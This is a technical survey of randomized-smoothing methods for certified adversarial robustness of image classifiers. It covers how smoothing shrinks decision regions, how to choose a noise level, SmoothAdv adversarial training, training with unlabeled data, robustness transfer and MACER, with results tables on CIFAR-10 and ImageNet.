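In Pal and Sulam's experiments, training with a noise level different from the smoothing level often gave better clean accuracy, as three earlier papers they cite had also observed. This matters most to someone who has a small target radius and wants to lose as little clean accuracy as possible. For larger radii, the test by Cohen and colleagues is more relevant, though it covers only one smoothing level. Training at the smoothing level is a sound default, and trying one or two neighboring levels is reasonable where computation allows.

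### How smoothing shrinks decision regions

A classifier's decision region for a class is the set of inputs it assigns to that class. Smoothing moves the boundaries of these regions. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* proves theorems about how they move, assuming a fixed base classifier and considering one class whose region has an idealized shape.

The simplest shape is a ball of radius $\rho$ in $d$ dimensions, where the best-placed input is the center. Noise has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so once $\sigma$ exceeds roughly $\rho/\sqrt{d}$, more than half of the center's noisy copies land outside the ball, and no input in the class can get a certificate. With $c$ classes, an input could still win the vote with a share just over $1/c$. Mohapatra and colleagues allow for this and prove that the region has begun to shrink by $\sigma = \rho\sqrt{c/(2(d-1))}$ and has vanished by $\sigma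 = \rho\sqrt{c/d}$. Any bounded region fits inside some ball, so the same limits apply to it.

They also plot the certified radius at the center against $\sigma$. The radius rises, peaks and then falls to zero. They attribute the rise to the factor $\sigma$ in the radius formula and the fall to the vanishing region. A calculation for a ball of radius 1 in 30 dimensions suggests a different explanation for the rise.

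| $\sigma$ | Radius at the center, $p_A$ known exactly | Best possible with 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.184 | 0 | 0 |

With $p_A$ known exactly, the radius starts near the true distance of 1 and only falls as $\sigma$ increases. The rise in the last column comes entirely from the sampling ceiling of $3.8\sigma$. So for a fixed region of this shape, more noise increases the certified radius until the ceiling no longer limits it, then reduces it. In practice, a separate network is trained for each $\sigma$, so part of the rise in real experiments may come from networks that have learned to withstand more noise.

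Regions that extend to infinity can also shrink if they are narrow. Mohapatra and colleagues consider a region inside a cone. Noise pushes inputs near the tip sideways out of the cone, so the tip of the smoothed region retreats by a distance proportional to $\sigma$. The region never vanishes, because further from the tip the cone is wide enough for noisy inputs to stay inside. In high dimensions, even a wide cone is narrow enough to shrink. The theorem applies to cones whose sides are up to 83° from the axis for CIFAR-10 and 75° for ImageNet (90° would be a flat boundary). With only two classes, any cone with an angle below 90° shrinks.

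One conclusion drawn from these results is too strong for trained networks, because it assumes that a class's region lies inside the volume occupied by the images. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 all lie within $\sqrt{d}/2$ of the center of the pixel range. With that radius, the two-class bound implies that a region must vanish at a noise level of about 0.71, whatever the dimension. Yet the networks above certify many images at $\sigma = 1.0$, so their regions evidently extend outside that volume. At this noise level, most noisy images have many pixel values below 0 or above 1, and the network learns to label those too, which extends its regions far beyond the volume of real images.

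The theories differ on whether noisy training also counteracts the shrinking. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that it enlarges compact classes, whereas in Pal and Sulam's analysis it shrinks an isolated ball a second time. They reach different results because Pal and Sulam's formula for the noise-trained classifier ignores the density of the data. If classes are equally common, a compact class has its images packed more tightly, so after blurring it outweighs its neighbors around its edge and its region grows. Without that extra density, the ball only shrinks. The expansion can also go too far. Under heavy noise, Mohapatra and colleagues expect some compact classes to take over parts of the other classes' regions.

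### What happens to each class, and where the average radius peaks

The same paper's measurements on real networks do not depend on the theorems. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels, up to three times the usual maximum, using the same $\sigma$ for training and smoothing.

| $\sigma$ | Accuracy on the worst class (%) | Accuracy on the best class (%) | Mean radius, correct inputs only | ACR |
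|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The average certified radius (ACR) peaks at 0.51, at $\sigma = 0.5$. The value at $\sigma = 1.0$ differs from this by less than the reported variation, so the peak could lie anywhere between the two. ACR is the product of clean accuracy and the mean radius of the correctly classified inputs. From $\sigma = 0.5$ to 1.0, the mean radius grows by about a third while accuracy, calculated from this product, falls from about 64% to 47%, so the two changes nearly cancel. Beyond that, accuracy falls faster than the mean radius grows, reaching about 18% at $\sigma = 3.0$.

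The mean radius of the correctly classified images keeps rising with $\sigma$, but much more slowly than $\sigma$ itself. It falls from $2.8\sigma$ at $\sigma = 0.12$ to $0.6\sigma$ at $\sigma = 3.0$. A radius of $0.6\sigma$ corresponds to only 73% of the vote, so under very heavy noise the vote is far from unanimous even on images classified correctly.

Accuracy falls much more for some classes than for others. Cats are the worst class at both $\sigma = 0.12$ and $\sigma = 1.0$, and at $\sigma = 1.0$ the classifier recognizes only about one in five of them. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes grows from 26 percentage points to 52 at $\sigma = 1.0$, then narrows because accuracy on the best class also starts to fall quickly. The ratio between the two accuracies rises at every step, from 1.4 to 34.

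This pattern is consistent with the shrinking theorems but does not confirm them, because Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure the shape of any trained network's decision regions. Class accuracies already ranged from 78% to 96% for a network with no noise, and heavy noise may hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Either of these would also produce uneven losses.

Without noisy training, the imbalance across classes is extreme. When they smoothed a clean-trained CIFAR-10 network at $\sigma = 0.5$, it classified 98% of one class correctly and no images from at least three quarters of the classes. This is direct evidence that the network gives nearly every noisy image the same label, as its chance-level accuracy already suggested.

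Mohapatra and colleagues also tried to reduce the imbalance by averaging the training loss over more noisy copies of each image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, increasing the number of copies from one to ten raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to 51%, and 25 copies raised it to 52%. With 50 copies, it dropped to zero. They take this drop as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise augmentation, but a failed training run is a more likely explanation because extra copies don't change the expected loss.

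### Choosing a noise level for a target radius

These results support a fairly simple procedure for someone who has a target radius $r$ and one network to deploy.

1. Decide how much clean accuracy is worth giving up, overall and on the worst class. Without such a limit, certified accuracy at $r$ alone will sometimes favor a much noisier network for a gain of a point.
2. Compute the smallest usable noise level. Pal and Sulam write it as $\sigma = r/\Phi^{-1}(s)$, where $s$ is the vote share one expects to reach. With the usual budget, unanimous votes give $\sigma = r/3.8$, and anything smaller certifies nothing at $r$.
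3. Pick two or three candidates above that minimum. In the tables of Cohen and colleagues, good values were around $r/2$ on CIFAR-10 and between $r/3$ and $r/2$ on ImageNet. A value equal to $r$ is worth including if the network struggles to reach 97.7% of the vote.
4. Train a separate network for each candidate, with the same noise in training as in smoothing.
5. Certify several hundred held-out images with each network, and compare certified accuracy at $r$, clean accuracy and accuracy by class. A budget of 10,000 noisy copies makes this ten times cheaper, but it lowers the ceiling to about $3.2\sigma$ and would unfairly rule out a candidate near $r/3.8$.
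6. Among the candidates whose certified accuracy at $r$ is within sampling error of the best, take the smallest $\sigma$. Then fix it and certify the test set with the full budget.

For a target radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the minimum $\sigma$ is 0.26, and the candidates might be 0.5 and 1.0. Both certify 22% of images at that radius in the table above, so the sixth step is to choose $\sigma = 0.5$, which has 19 points higher clean accuracy.

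## 2019: adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

For a fixed $\sigma$, only a better base classifier can raise the certified radius, and Gaussian training does not directly optimize that radius. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proposed SmoothAdv, which comes closer to doing so. It trains the network on noisy copies of images that an attack has pushed towards a mistake. Certification stays as Cohen and colleagues defined it, so any gain comes from the base classifier.

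The idea builds on adversarial training, the best of the empirical defenses at the time. At each training step, the method searches the neighborhood of an image for the point where the current network does worst, then updates the weights to classify that point correctly. For images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the goal is

$$\min_{\text{weights}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \text{loss}(x', y_i),$$

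where $\epsilon$ is the attack radius, the largest L2 distance by which the attack may move an image. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it with a few steps of gradient ascent on the pixels.

Adversarial training alone does not guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may still succeed. With smoothing, the guarantee comes from the vote and holds for any base classifier, so a weak attack during training leads to smaller certified radii but never to a false certificate.

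### Attacking the averaged prediction

The adversary faces the smoothed classifier, so that is what the attack should target. Votes give no useful gradient, and Salman and colleagues therefore attack the soft smoothed classifier. Write $F_y$ for the network's softmax output for the true class $y$, and $\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$ for the smoothing noise. The attack looks for

$$\hat x = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon} \; -\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x'+\eta)\big].$$

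Cohen and colleagues had suggested a very similar objective, $\mathbb{E}_{\eta}[-\log F_y(x'+\eta)]$, and found it ineffective as an attack. It differs only in taking the logarithm before averaging rather than after.

Suppose that there are two noisy copies of an image, and that the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The average is 0.5, so the first objective is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. The second is the average of 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20. What matters to an attack is how each value changes as the image moves. With $p_j$ for the true-class probability on copy $j$, the gradient of the first objective is

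$$\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\Big) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}\,\nabla(-\log p_j),$$

while the second objective gives every copy the same weight, $1/m$.

In a two-class problem, the slope of $-\log p_j$ with respect to the network's raw score has magnitude $1-p_j$, which is 0.1 for the first copy and 0.9 for the second. Under the second objective, the copies contribute 0.05 and 0.45 to the slope, so nine tenths of the total comes from the copy that the network already gets wrong, where an attacker gains no votes. The weights in the first objective, 0.9 and 0.1, exactly cancel this imbalance, and each copy contributes 0.09.

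For the same two copies, lowering the true-class probability of the misclassified copy from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 2.30 to the second objective but only 0.10 to the first, and changes no votes. Lowering the other copy's from 0.9 to 0.4 changes its vote in a two-class problem, and adds 0.69 to the first objective and 0.41 to the second. An attack on the average therefore concentrates on copies whose votes it can still change.

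The average softmax output still differs from a vote. Salman and colleagues note that sharpening the softmax would bring the two closer but make the optimization harder, and they leave the idea for later work.

### One training step

The attack needs a gradient of an expectation over noise, which it estimates from $m$ noise draws. One step of SmoothAdv goes as follows for each image in a batch:

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, and set $\hat x = x$.
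2. Run the copies $\hat x + \eta_j$ through the network, average the probabilities of the true class, and compute the gradient of minus the log of this average with respect to $\hat x$.
3. Move $\hat x$ along the gradient. If it is now more than $\epsilon$ from $x$, pull it back to that distance.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the attack has taken $T$ steps.
5. Add the same $m$ noise vectors to the final $\hat x$, and update the weights using the ordinary cross-entropy on these $m$ copies.

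The third step describes projected gradient descent (PGD), which Salman and colleagues ran with a step size of $2\epsilon/T$. As an alternative, they used the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which looks for the closest misclassified point instead of the worst point within a fixed distance. DDN shrinks the perturbation after a success and enlarges it after a failure. For both attacks, the radius starts at zero and grows to its full value over the first ten epochs.

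Salman and colleagues use the same noise draws in every attack step and in the weight update, which they say helps to stabilize the attack. Reuse probably also helps when $m$ is small, because a perturbation that works for a few noise draws may do much less harm with fresh ones, and a weight update that used fresh draws would then not correct the weakness the attack had found.

The weight update still averages the log losses of the separate copies, as Gaussian training does. Only the attack uses the log of the average, and with one draw ($m=1$) this is the same as the average of the logs. Every SmoothAdv network for ImageNet used $m=1$, so the choice between the two objectives did not contribute to the gains on ImageNet, though it may matter for attacks that use many draws.

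### Why the unbiased gradient was weak

The gradient in the second step is biased, since the log of a sample average is not, on average, the log of the true mean. An unbiased alternative exists. The logarithm does not affect which $x'$ is worst, so an attack can simply minimize the mean probability $G_y(x') = \mathbb{E}_\eta[F_y(x'+\eta)]$. A result known as Stein's lemma gives its gradient without differentiating the network:

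$$\nabla G_y(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\,F_y(x'+\eta)\Big].$$

Averaging the bracket over $m$ draws gives an unbiased estimate. It saves memory because it needs no backpropagation, and it works even on the votes themselves. Salman and colleagues found it quite weak as an attack and suspected its variance was too high.

A calculation supports them. Their paper's new proof of the certificate shows that $\Phi^{-1}(G_y)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, so the gradient of $G_y$ has a length of at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about 0.8 at $\sigma=0.5$. In the most favorable case, a flat boundary gives half of the noisy copies a probability of 1 and the other half 0. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the random error in an estimate from $m$ draws then has a length of about $78/\sqrt{m}$. With 128 draws, the error is nearly 7, almost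 nine times the length of the gradient. Making them equal would take nearly 10,000 draws. Backpropagation avoids most of this error because it uses the network's actual slope at each noisy copy.

### How the attack sets a target radius

Training on $\hat x$ is supposed to raise $p_A$ at the original image $x$, and the worst case behind the certificate suggests why. In that case the decision boundary is flat and the vote share at $\hat x$ is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \epsilon/\sigma)$, so classifying $\hat x$ correctly amounts to certifying a radius of $\epsilon$ at $x$. Cohen and colleagues had wanted to train for a chosen radius, and the attack offers a differentiable way to approximate this.

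The table shows how much the loss falls when the vote share at $x$ improves, with $\sigma=0.5$, $\epsilon=1.0$, and softmax outputs treated as votes.

| Change in vote share at $x$ | Gaussian training | With an attack of radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Under Gaussian training, raising the correct class's share of the vote from 90% to 99% lowers the loss about a seventh as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. With the attack, it lowers the loss two thirds as much. Training with the attack therefore puts relatively more weight on winning the last few votes and less on improving hard inputs. These figures assume a flat decision boundary, which real networks don't have, so they are only a guide.

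### Certified accuracy

Salman and colleagues used the same architectures, batch size and learning-rate schedule as Cohen and colleagues to make the comparison direct, but they changed the number of epochs on CIFAR-10. They reported these certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
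| SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 26 | 20 | 17 |

The CIFAR-10 results include three variants with extra training images.

| Radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv, pre-trained on ImageNet | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| SmoothAdv, with unlabeled images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
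| SmoothAdv, with both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

Each entry comes from the best network for that radius, and SmoothAdv had many more networks to choose from than Gaussian training. Its basic grid on CIFAR-10 has four noise levels, four attack radii, four values of $m$, five values of $T$ and two attacks, for 640 combinations in total. The appendix reports several hundred networks, compared with four for Gaussian training. Salman and colleagues also chose the best networks by their accuracy on the test images. With 10,000 test images, this selection might inflate the figures by a point or two, which is small compared with gains of up to 16 points. On ImageNet, they tested 24 SmoothAdv settings and three Gaussian ones on only 500 images, so luck could account for a few of the 7 to 11 points gained.

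The baseline is also uncertain at large radii. At radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10, the main table lists 7% for Gaussian training, but the appendix lists 10% for the same method at $\sigma=1.0$. Using the appendix figure reduces the gain from 11 points to 8.

Other measurements in the paper suggest that most of the improvement is real. Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD and 128 noise draws. Those networks' accuracy under attack, an upper bound on their robust accuracy, was lower than the SmoothAdv networks' certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, so a looser certificate for the Gaussian-trained networks cannot explain the gap. SmoothAdv also made the votes more decisive. For the best networks at radius 2.0, certification abstained on 13% of images with SmoothAdv and 30% with Gaussian training. In an appendix, *Augment then Smooth* (2023)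 still describes SmoothAdv as one of the most effective training methods for smoothing.

### Attacking the base network is not enough

SmoothAdv networks certified more images at every radius than networks trained with two simpler methods, which applied standard adversarial training to the base network and then smoothed the result. In the first, Salman and colleagues trained the network on adversarial examples computed for the base classifier on clean images. In the second, they added Gaussian noise to these examples before the weight update.

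They attribute the difference to the training objective, which matches the certification goal only for SmoothAdv. But they ran all three methods with $m=1$, where the SmoothAdv attack amounts to a standard attack on the base network at a noisy image. The methods differ in where the attack happens. On a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma=0.5$, the noise has an L2 norm of about 28, while the perturbation has a norm of at most 2. A direction that fools the network at the clean image may do little at a point so far away, so adding noise after the attack probably removes much of its effect. The difference in this comparison seems to come from whether the attack takes the noise into account.

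The number of draws matters more when SmoothAdv is used to attack a trained network. With one draw, it was weaker than standard PGD on the base classifier. It became stronger with more draws, but did not noticeably improve beyond 128.

### The attack radius and clean accuracy

Like raising $\sigma$, raising the attack radius during training can increase certified radii but lower clean accuracy. The table lists certified accuracies (in percent) on CIFAR-10 for networks trained at $\sigma=0.5$ with $T=2$ attack steps.

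| Training | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65 | 41 | 23 | 9 |
| $\epsilon = 0.25$, $m=1$ | 64 | 46 | 30 | 15 |
| $\epsilon = 0.5$, $m=1$ | 63 | 47 | 30 | 19 |
| $\epsilon = 1.0$, $m=1$ | 57 | 46 | 33 | 23 |
| $\epsilon = 2.0$, $m=1$ | 47 | 41 | 35 | 26 |
| $\epsilon = 2.0$, $m=8$ | 57 | 46 | 38 | 28 |

(The appendix lists the same $m=1$ results under DDN in one table and under PGD in another. PGD is the likelier label, because on ImageNet only the PGD networks lost much clean accuracy as $\epsilon$ grew.)

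Training with a small attack radius improves robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. At $\epsilon=0.5$, clean accuracy falls by two points and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rises by seven. Increasing $\epsilon$ from there to 2.0 with $m=1$ lowers clean accuracy by another 16 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by five more, a tradeoff few people would accept. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, describe this tradeoff as one between inputs, in which more robustness on one image can reduce accuracy on others.

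Using eight noise draws instead of one recovers ten points of clean accuracy at $\epsilon=2.0$ and improves every other column. An attack with $m=1$ can tailor its perturbation to a single noise vector. A real adversary must choose the perturbation before the classifier draws its noise, so the perturbation has to work on average over all noise vectors. Training with $m=1$ therefore defends against an attacker stronger than any real one, which lowers the network's accuracy. With eight draws, one perturbation has to work on eight noisy copies of the input, which is closer to the real threat. The weight update also uses the extra copies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the attack.

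SmoothAdv can lower clean accuracy even where the summary figures show a gain. For the best networks at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues list clean accuracies of 57% for SmoothAdv and 47% for Gaussian training, but that Gaussian network uses $\sigma=1.0$. Cohen and colleagues' network at $\sigma=0.5$ certified the same 22% at radius 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 66%. Compared with that network, SmoothAdv gains 16 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and loses 9 points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the best networks at radii up to 3.0 lose only about two points of clean accuracy, and the best at radius 3.5 loses nine.

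Training failed completely for three of the CIFAR-10 networks, all with $m=4$ or $m=8$. Their certified accuracy is 9% or 10% at every radius below the sampling ceiling, so they evidently give every image the same label. One of them, trained at $\sigma=1.0$, certifies 10% of images at radius 2.25, more than the appendix lists for Gaussian training. At such large radii, a certified accuracy near 10% on ten classes does not show that a classifier is useful.

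### More training images

Another way to improve the base classifier is to give it more images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that these images do not need labels, because robustness mostly requires predictions to stay the same near an image, whatever its class. Their method, robust self-training, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images.
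2. Use it to label a large set of unlabeled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a loss designed for robustness.

For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most images in that collection don't belong to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier to recognize those classes plus an eleventh for everything else, and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten. They excluded any image close to one in the test set.

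For smoothing, they added a loss term that penalizes differences between the network's predictions on noisy and clean versions of an image, instead of using SmoothAdv. At $\sigma=0.25$, the extra images raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with the same training without them. For example, certified accuracy at radius 0.435 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%.

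Labels mattered little. On SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and lost less than a point compared with using the true labels. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labels plus the unlabeled images beat training on all 50,000 labels without the unlabeled images. The amount and relevance of the images mattered more. A fifth of the unlabeled images gave about half the gain, and a set in which only half of the images were relevant still helped. Cutout and AutoAugment, two popular ways of altering existing images, brought essentially no improvement in robustness.

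Salman and colleagues combined the same 500,000 images with SmoothAdv. Each training step used either a labeled or a pseudo-labeled batch, with the loss on pseudo-labeled batches scaled by a factor between 0.1 and 1. They also pre-trained a network to classify ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, using SmoothAdv from the start. They then replaced its final layer and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 30 more epochs.

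Either approach adds seven points at radius 0.25 and four or five at 0.5 and 0.75, but at most two at radius 1.0 and beyond. Using both is hardly better than using one. The large radii depend on networks trained under heavy noise, and Gao and colleagues had found that noise lowers accuracy on the training images as well as the test images. Extra images help a network much less when it cannot fit its training set than when it fits the set but generalizes poorly, which would explain why the benefit fades as the radius grows.

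### What the attack costs

Gaussian training runs one forward and backward pass per image in each epoch. With $T$ attack steps and $m$ noise draws, SmoothAdv runs $m$ such passes for each attack step and $m$ more for the weight update, or $m(T+1)$ in total. The ImageNet setting that needs the least compute uses one step and one draw, which doubles the compute of Gaussian training. Ten steps with eight draws multiply it by 88.

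Measured times fit this count. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, report training times on one NVIDIA V100 of 8 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with $T=2$ and $m=4$, and 15.5 hours with $m=8$. The count may also explain why published comparisons disagree. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, found SmoothAdv 46 times slower than standard training and slower than MACER, while Liu and colleagues found it faster than MACER. By this count, ten steps with four draws would make training 44 times slower than standard training, whereas Liu and colleagues' settings would make it 12 to 24 times slower.

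The method takes more time than training one network, because the best attack radius and number of draws change with $\sigma$ and so need tuning at each noise level. Liu and colleagues complain of heavy tuning for this reason. They used $\epsilon=1.0$ at $\sigma=0.25$ but $\epsilon=2.0$ at the two higher noise levels. Two attack steps with $m=4$ or $m=8$ seem a sensible starting point, leaving mainly $\epsilon$ to tune.

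### Transferring robustness from a trained network

Vaishnavi and colleagues proposed running the expensive training once and then copying the result into other networks. Their method, Certified Robustness Transfer, trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an already robust base classifier (the teacher) on noisy images. With $F^{\text{teacher}}$ and $F^{\text{student}}$ for the two networks' softmax outputs, the loss is

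$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|F^{\text{teacher}}(x_i+\eta_i) - F^{\text{student}}(x_i+\eta_i)\big\|_2 .$$

Training uses no attack and draws noise once per image at each step. The only computation it adds to Gaussian training is a forward pass through the teacher, and the loss does not use the labels.

The justification is short. For the true class $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[F^{\text{student}}_y\big] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[F^{\text{teacher}}_y\big] - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[F^{\text{teacher}}_y - F^{\text{student}}_y\big],$$

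so a student that matches its teacher closely on noisy images has nearly the same average probability for the true class. Vaishnavi and colleagues drop the first term on the right, which is never negative, and present the rest as a lower bound. Without that term the bound is useless, since it is zero even for a perfect match. With it, the argument explains why a good teacher produces a good student, but gives no reason to expect the student to do better.

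Most of their tests trained the teacher with SmoothMix, a later relative of SmoothAdv that needs less compute. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, a ResNet-110 teacher had an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.550. Three students with newer architectures reached 0.554 to 0.564, slightly above both the teacher and the same architectures trained directly with SmoothMix. Training the students took 11.7 hours in total, about an eighth of the 96.2 hours for direct training. Including the 19 hours spent training the teacher raises this to about a third, though later students can reuse the same teacher. Students also worked as teachers, with no loss of ACR over a chain of three.

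If no teacher exists, one can train a small network first and transfer its robustness to a larger one. On CIFAR-10, transferring from a ResNet-20 to a ResNet-110 halved the total training time and lowered the ACR from 0.550 to 0.540. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$, where the savings would matter most, the ACR fell by much more. The entries are ACRs on 500 images.

| Training method | ResNet-18 teacher | ResNet-50 student | ResNet-50 trained directly |
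|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude from these results that transfer remains effective on ImageNet, because each student matches its teacher. But a ResNet-50 trained directly with SmoothAdv has an ACR 20% higher than the student's, so the student gains nothing from being larger than its teacher. Transfer works well for replacing a robust network with another of similar capacity, but for a much larger network, direct SmoothAdv training is still worth the extra compute.

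## 2020: maximizing the certified radius directly

SmoothAdv enlarges the certified radius indirectly, by training on attacked images, and the attack accounts for most of its computation. In 2020 two groups instead put the radius, or a close stand-in for it, into the training loss. One of the resulting methods, MACER ("maximizing the certified radius") by Zhai and colleagues, needs no attack.

### Two ways to miss a target radius

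Take a target radius $r$, and let $R$ be the certified radius of image $x$ with label $y$. The smoothed classifier $g$ can miss the target in two ways. It can return the wrong class, or it can return the right class with a radius that is too small:

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{not certified at } r] \;=\; \mathbf{1}[g(x)\ne y] \;+\; \mathbf{1}[g(x)=y,\; R<r].$$

Neither term has a useful gradient, so Zhai and colleagues replace each with a loss meant to be at least as large. For the first they use the cross-entropy. (With natural logarithms it can fall to 0.69 on a misclassified image, a little short of the required 1, but rescaling would fix that.) For the second they use a hinge loss, which grows in proportion to the shortfall below some threshold and is zero above it:

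$$\lambda\,\max\{r+s-R,\;0\}\cdot\mathbf{1}[g(x)=y],$$

where $s$ is a positive margin and $\lambda\ge 1/s$. If $R$ is below $r$, the shortfall exceeds $s$ and the loss exceeds 1, as required.

The indicator sets the radius term to zero for misclassified images, because a larger radius around a wrong prediction makes the mistake harder to correct. These images contribute only to the cross-entropy term.

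### A radius with a gradient

MACER uses the general radius formula of Cohen and colleagues,

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big],$$

where $p_y$ is the true class's share of the vote and $p_2$ is that of the strongest other class. The true shares change smoothly with the network's weights, but vote counts from a few noisy copies do not.

Zhai and colleagues therefore average softmax outputs over the copies, as SmoothAdv does in its attack, but they first sharpen the softmax. If $u_c(x)$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, then

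$$F_c(x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta u_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta u_{c'}(x)}}.$$

$\beta$ is the inverse temperature. Suppose there are only two classes, and the true class leads by 0.2 in raw score. With $\beta=1$, the ordinary softmax, the true class gets a probability of 0.55. With $\beta=16$ it gets 0.96, much closer to the full vote it would get in a count. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the average approaches the vote share.

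The soft radius is also a valid certificate for the soft smoothed classifier. But when Zhai and colleagues certified the same networks both ways, counting votes consistently gave larger radii, so they used the soft version only in training.

MACER's loss uses the general formula for the radius, while most papers certify the usual $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, the general radius is never smaller than the usual one, and it can be positive even when $p_A$ is below one half. If the true class has 60% of the vote and the runner-up 20%, the general radius is $0.55\sigma$ and the usual one $0.25\sigma$. MACER is trained partly to split the remaining votes among several wrong classes, but its certified accuracy doesn't reflect this because it is computed with the usual radius.

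### What the hinge is for

The slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.5 at $p=0.5$, 38 at $p=0.99$ and about 2,500 at $p=0.9999$, and it grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1. Zhai and colleagues warn that maximizing the radius directly therefore makes gradients explode. The hinge prevents this by removing images above the threshold from the radius term. Zhai and colleagues prove that the slope stays bounded for the remaining images.

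The bound is loose, though, since with two classes and the paper's settings the slope can still reach about 7,500. Much of the limit on the gradient comes from the softmax, which is almost flat near $p=1$, so a change in raw score hardly moves $p$. For two classes the product of the two slopes is $\beta\,p(1-p)/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, and this falls from $0.63\beta$ at $p=0.5$ to $0.30\beta$ at $p=0.999$. In exact arithmetic, the gradient with respect to the raw scores would therefore not explode. The practical danger is rounding. In single precision, a probability within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of 1 becomes exactly 1, its radius becomes infinite, and the computer has to multiply an infinite slope by a slope of zero.

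### The full loss, and one image through it

Let $\bar F_c(x)$ be the average of $F_c$ over $m$ noisy copies of $x$, and let $\hat R(x)$ be the soft radius computed from these averages. The loss for one image is

$$-\log \bar F_y(x)\;+\;\lambda\,\max\Big\{\frac{\gamma\sigma}{2}-\hat R(x),\;0\Big\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\bar F_y(x)\text{ is the largest average}\big].$$

The setting $\gamma$ replaces the target radius and its margin. With $m=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the loss reduces to the Gaussian training loss. With more copies ($m>1$), the first term is the log of an average instead of an average of logs, so MACER doesn't rely on Jensen's inequality as Gaussian training does.

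| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies per image, $m$ | 16 | 2 |
| Weight of the radius term, $\lambda$, at $\sigma=0.25$ / 0.5 / 1.0 | 12 / 4 / 0, then 12 | 6 / 3 / 3 |
| Hinge threshold, $\gamma$ | 8 | 8 |
| Inverse temperature, $\beta$ | 16 | 16 |
| Epochs | 440 | 120 |

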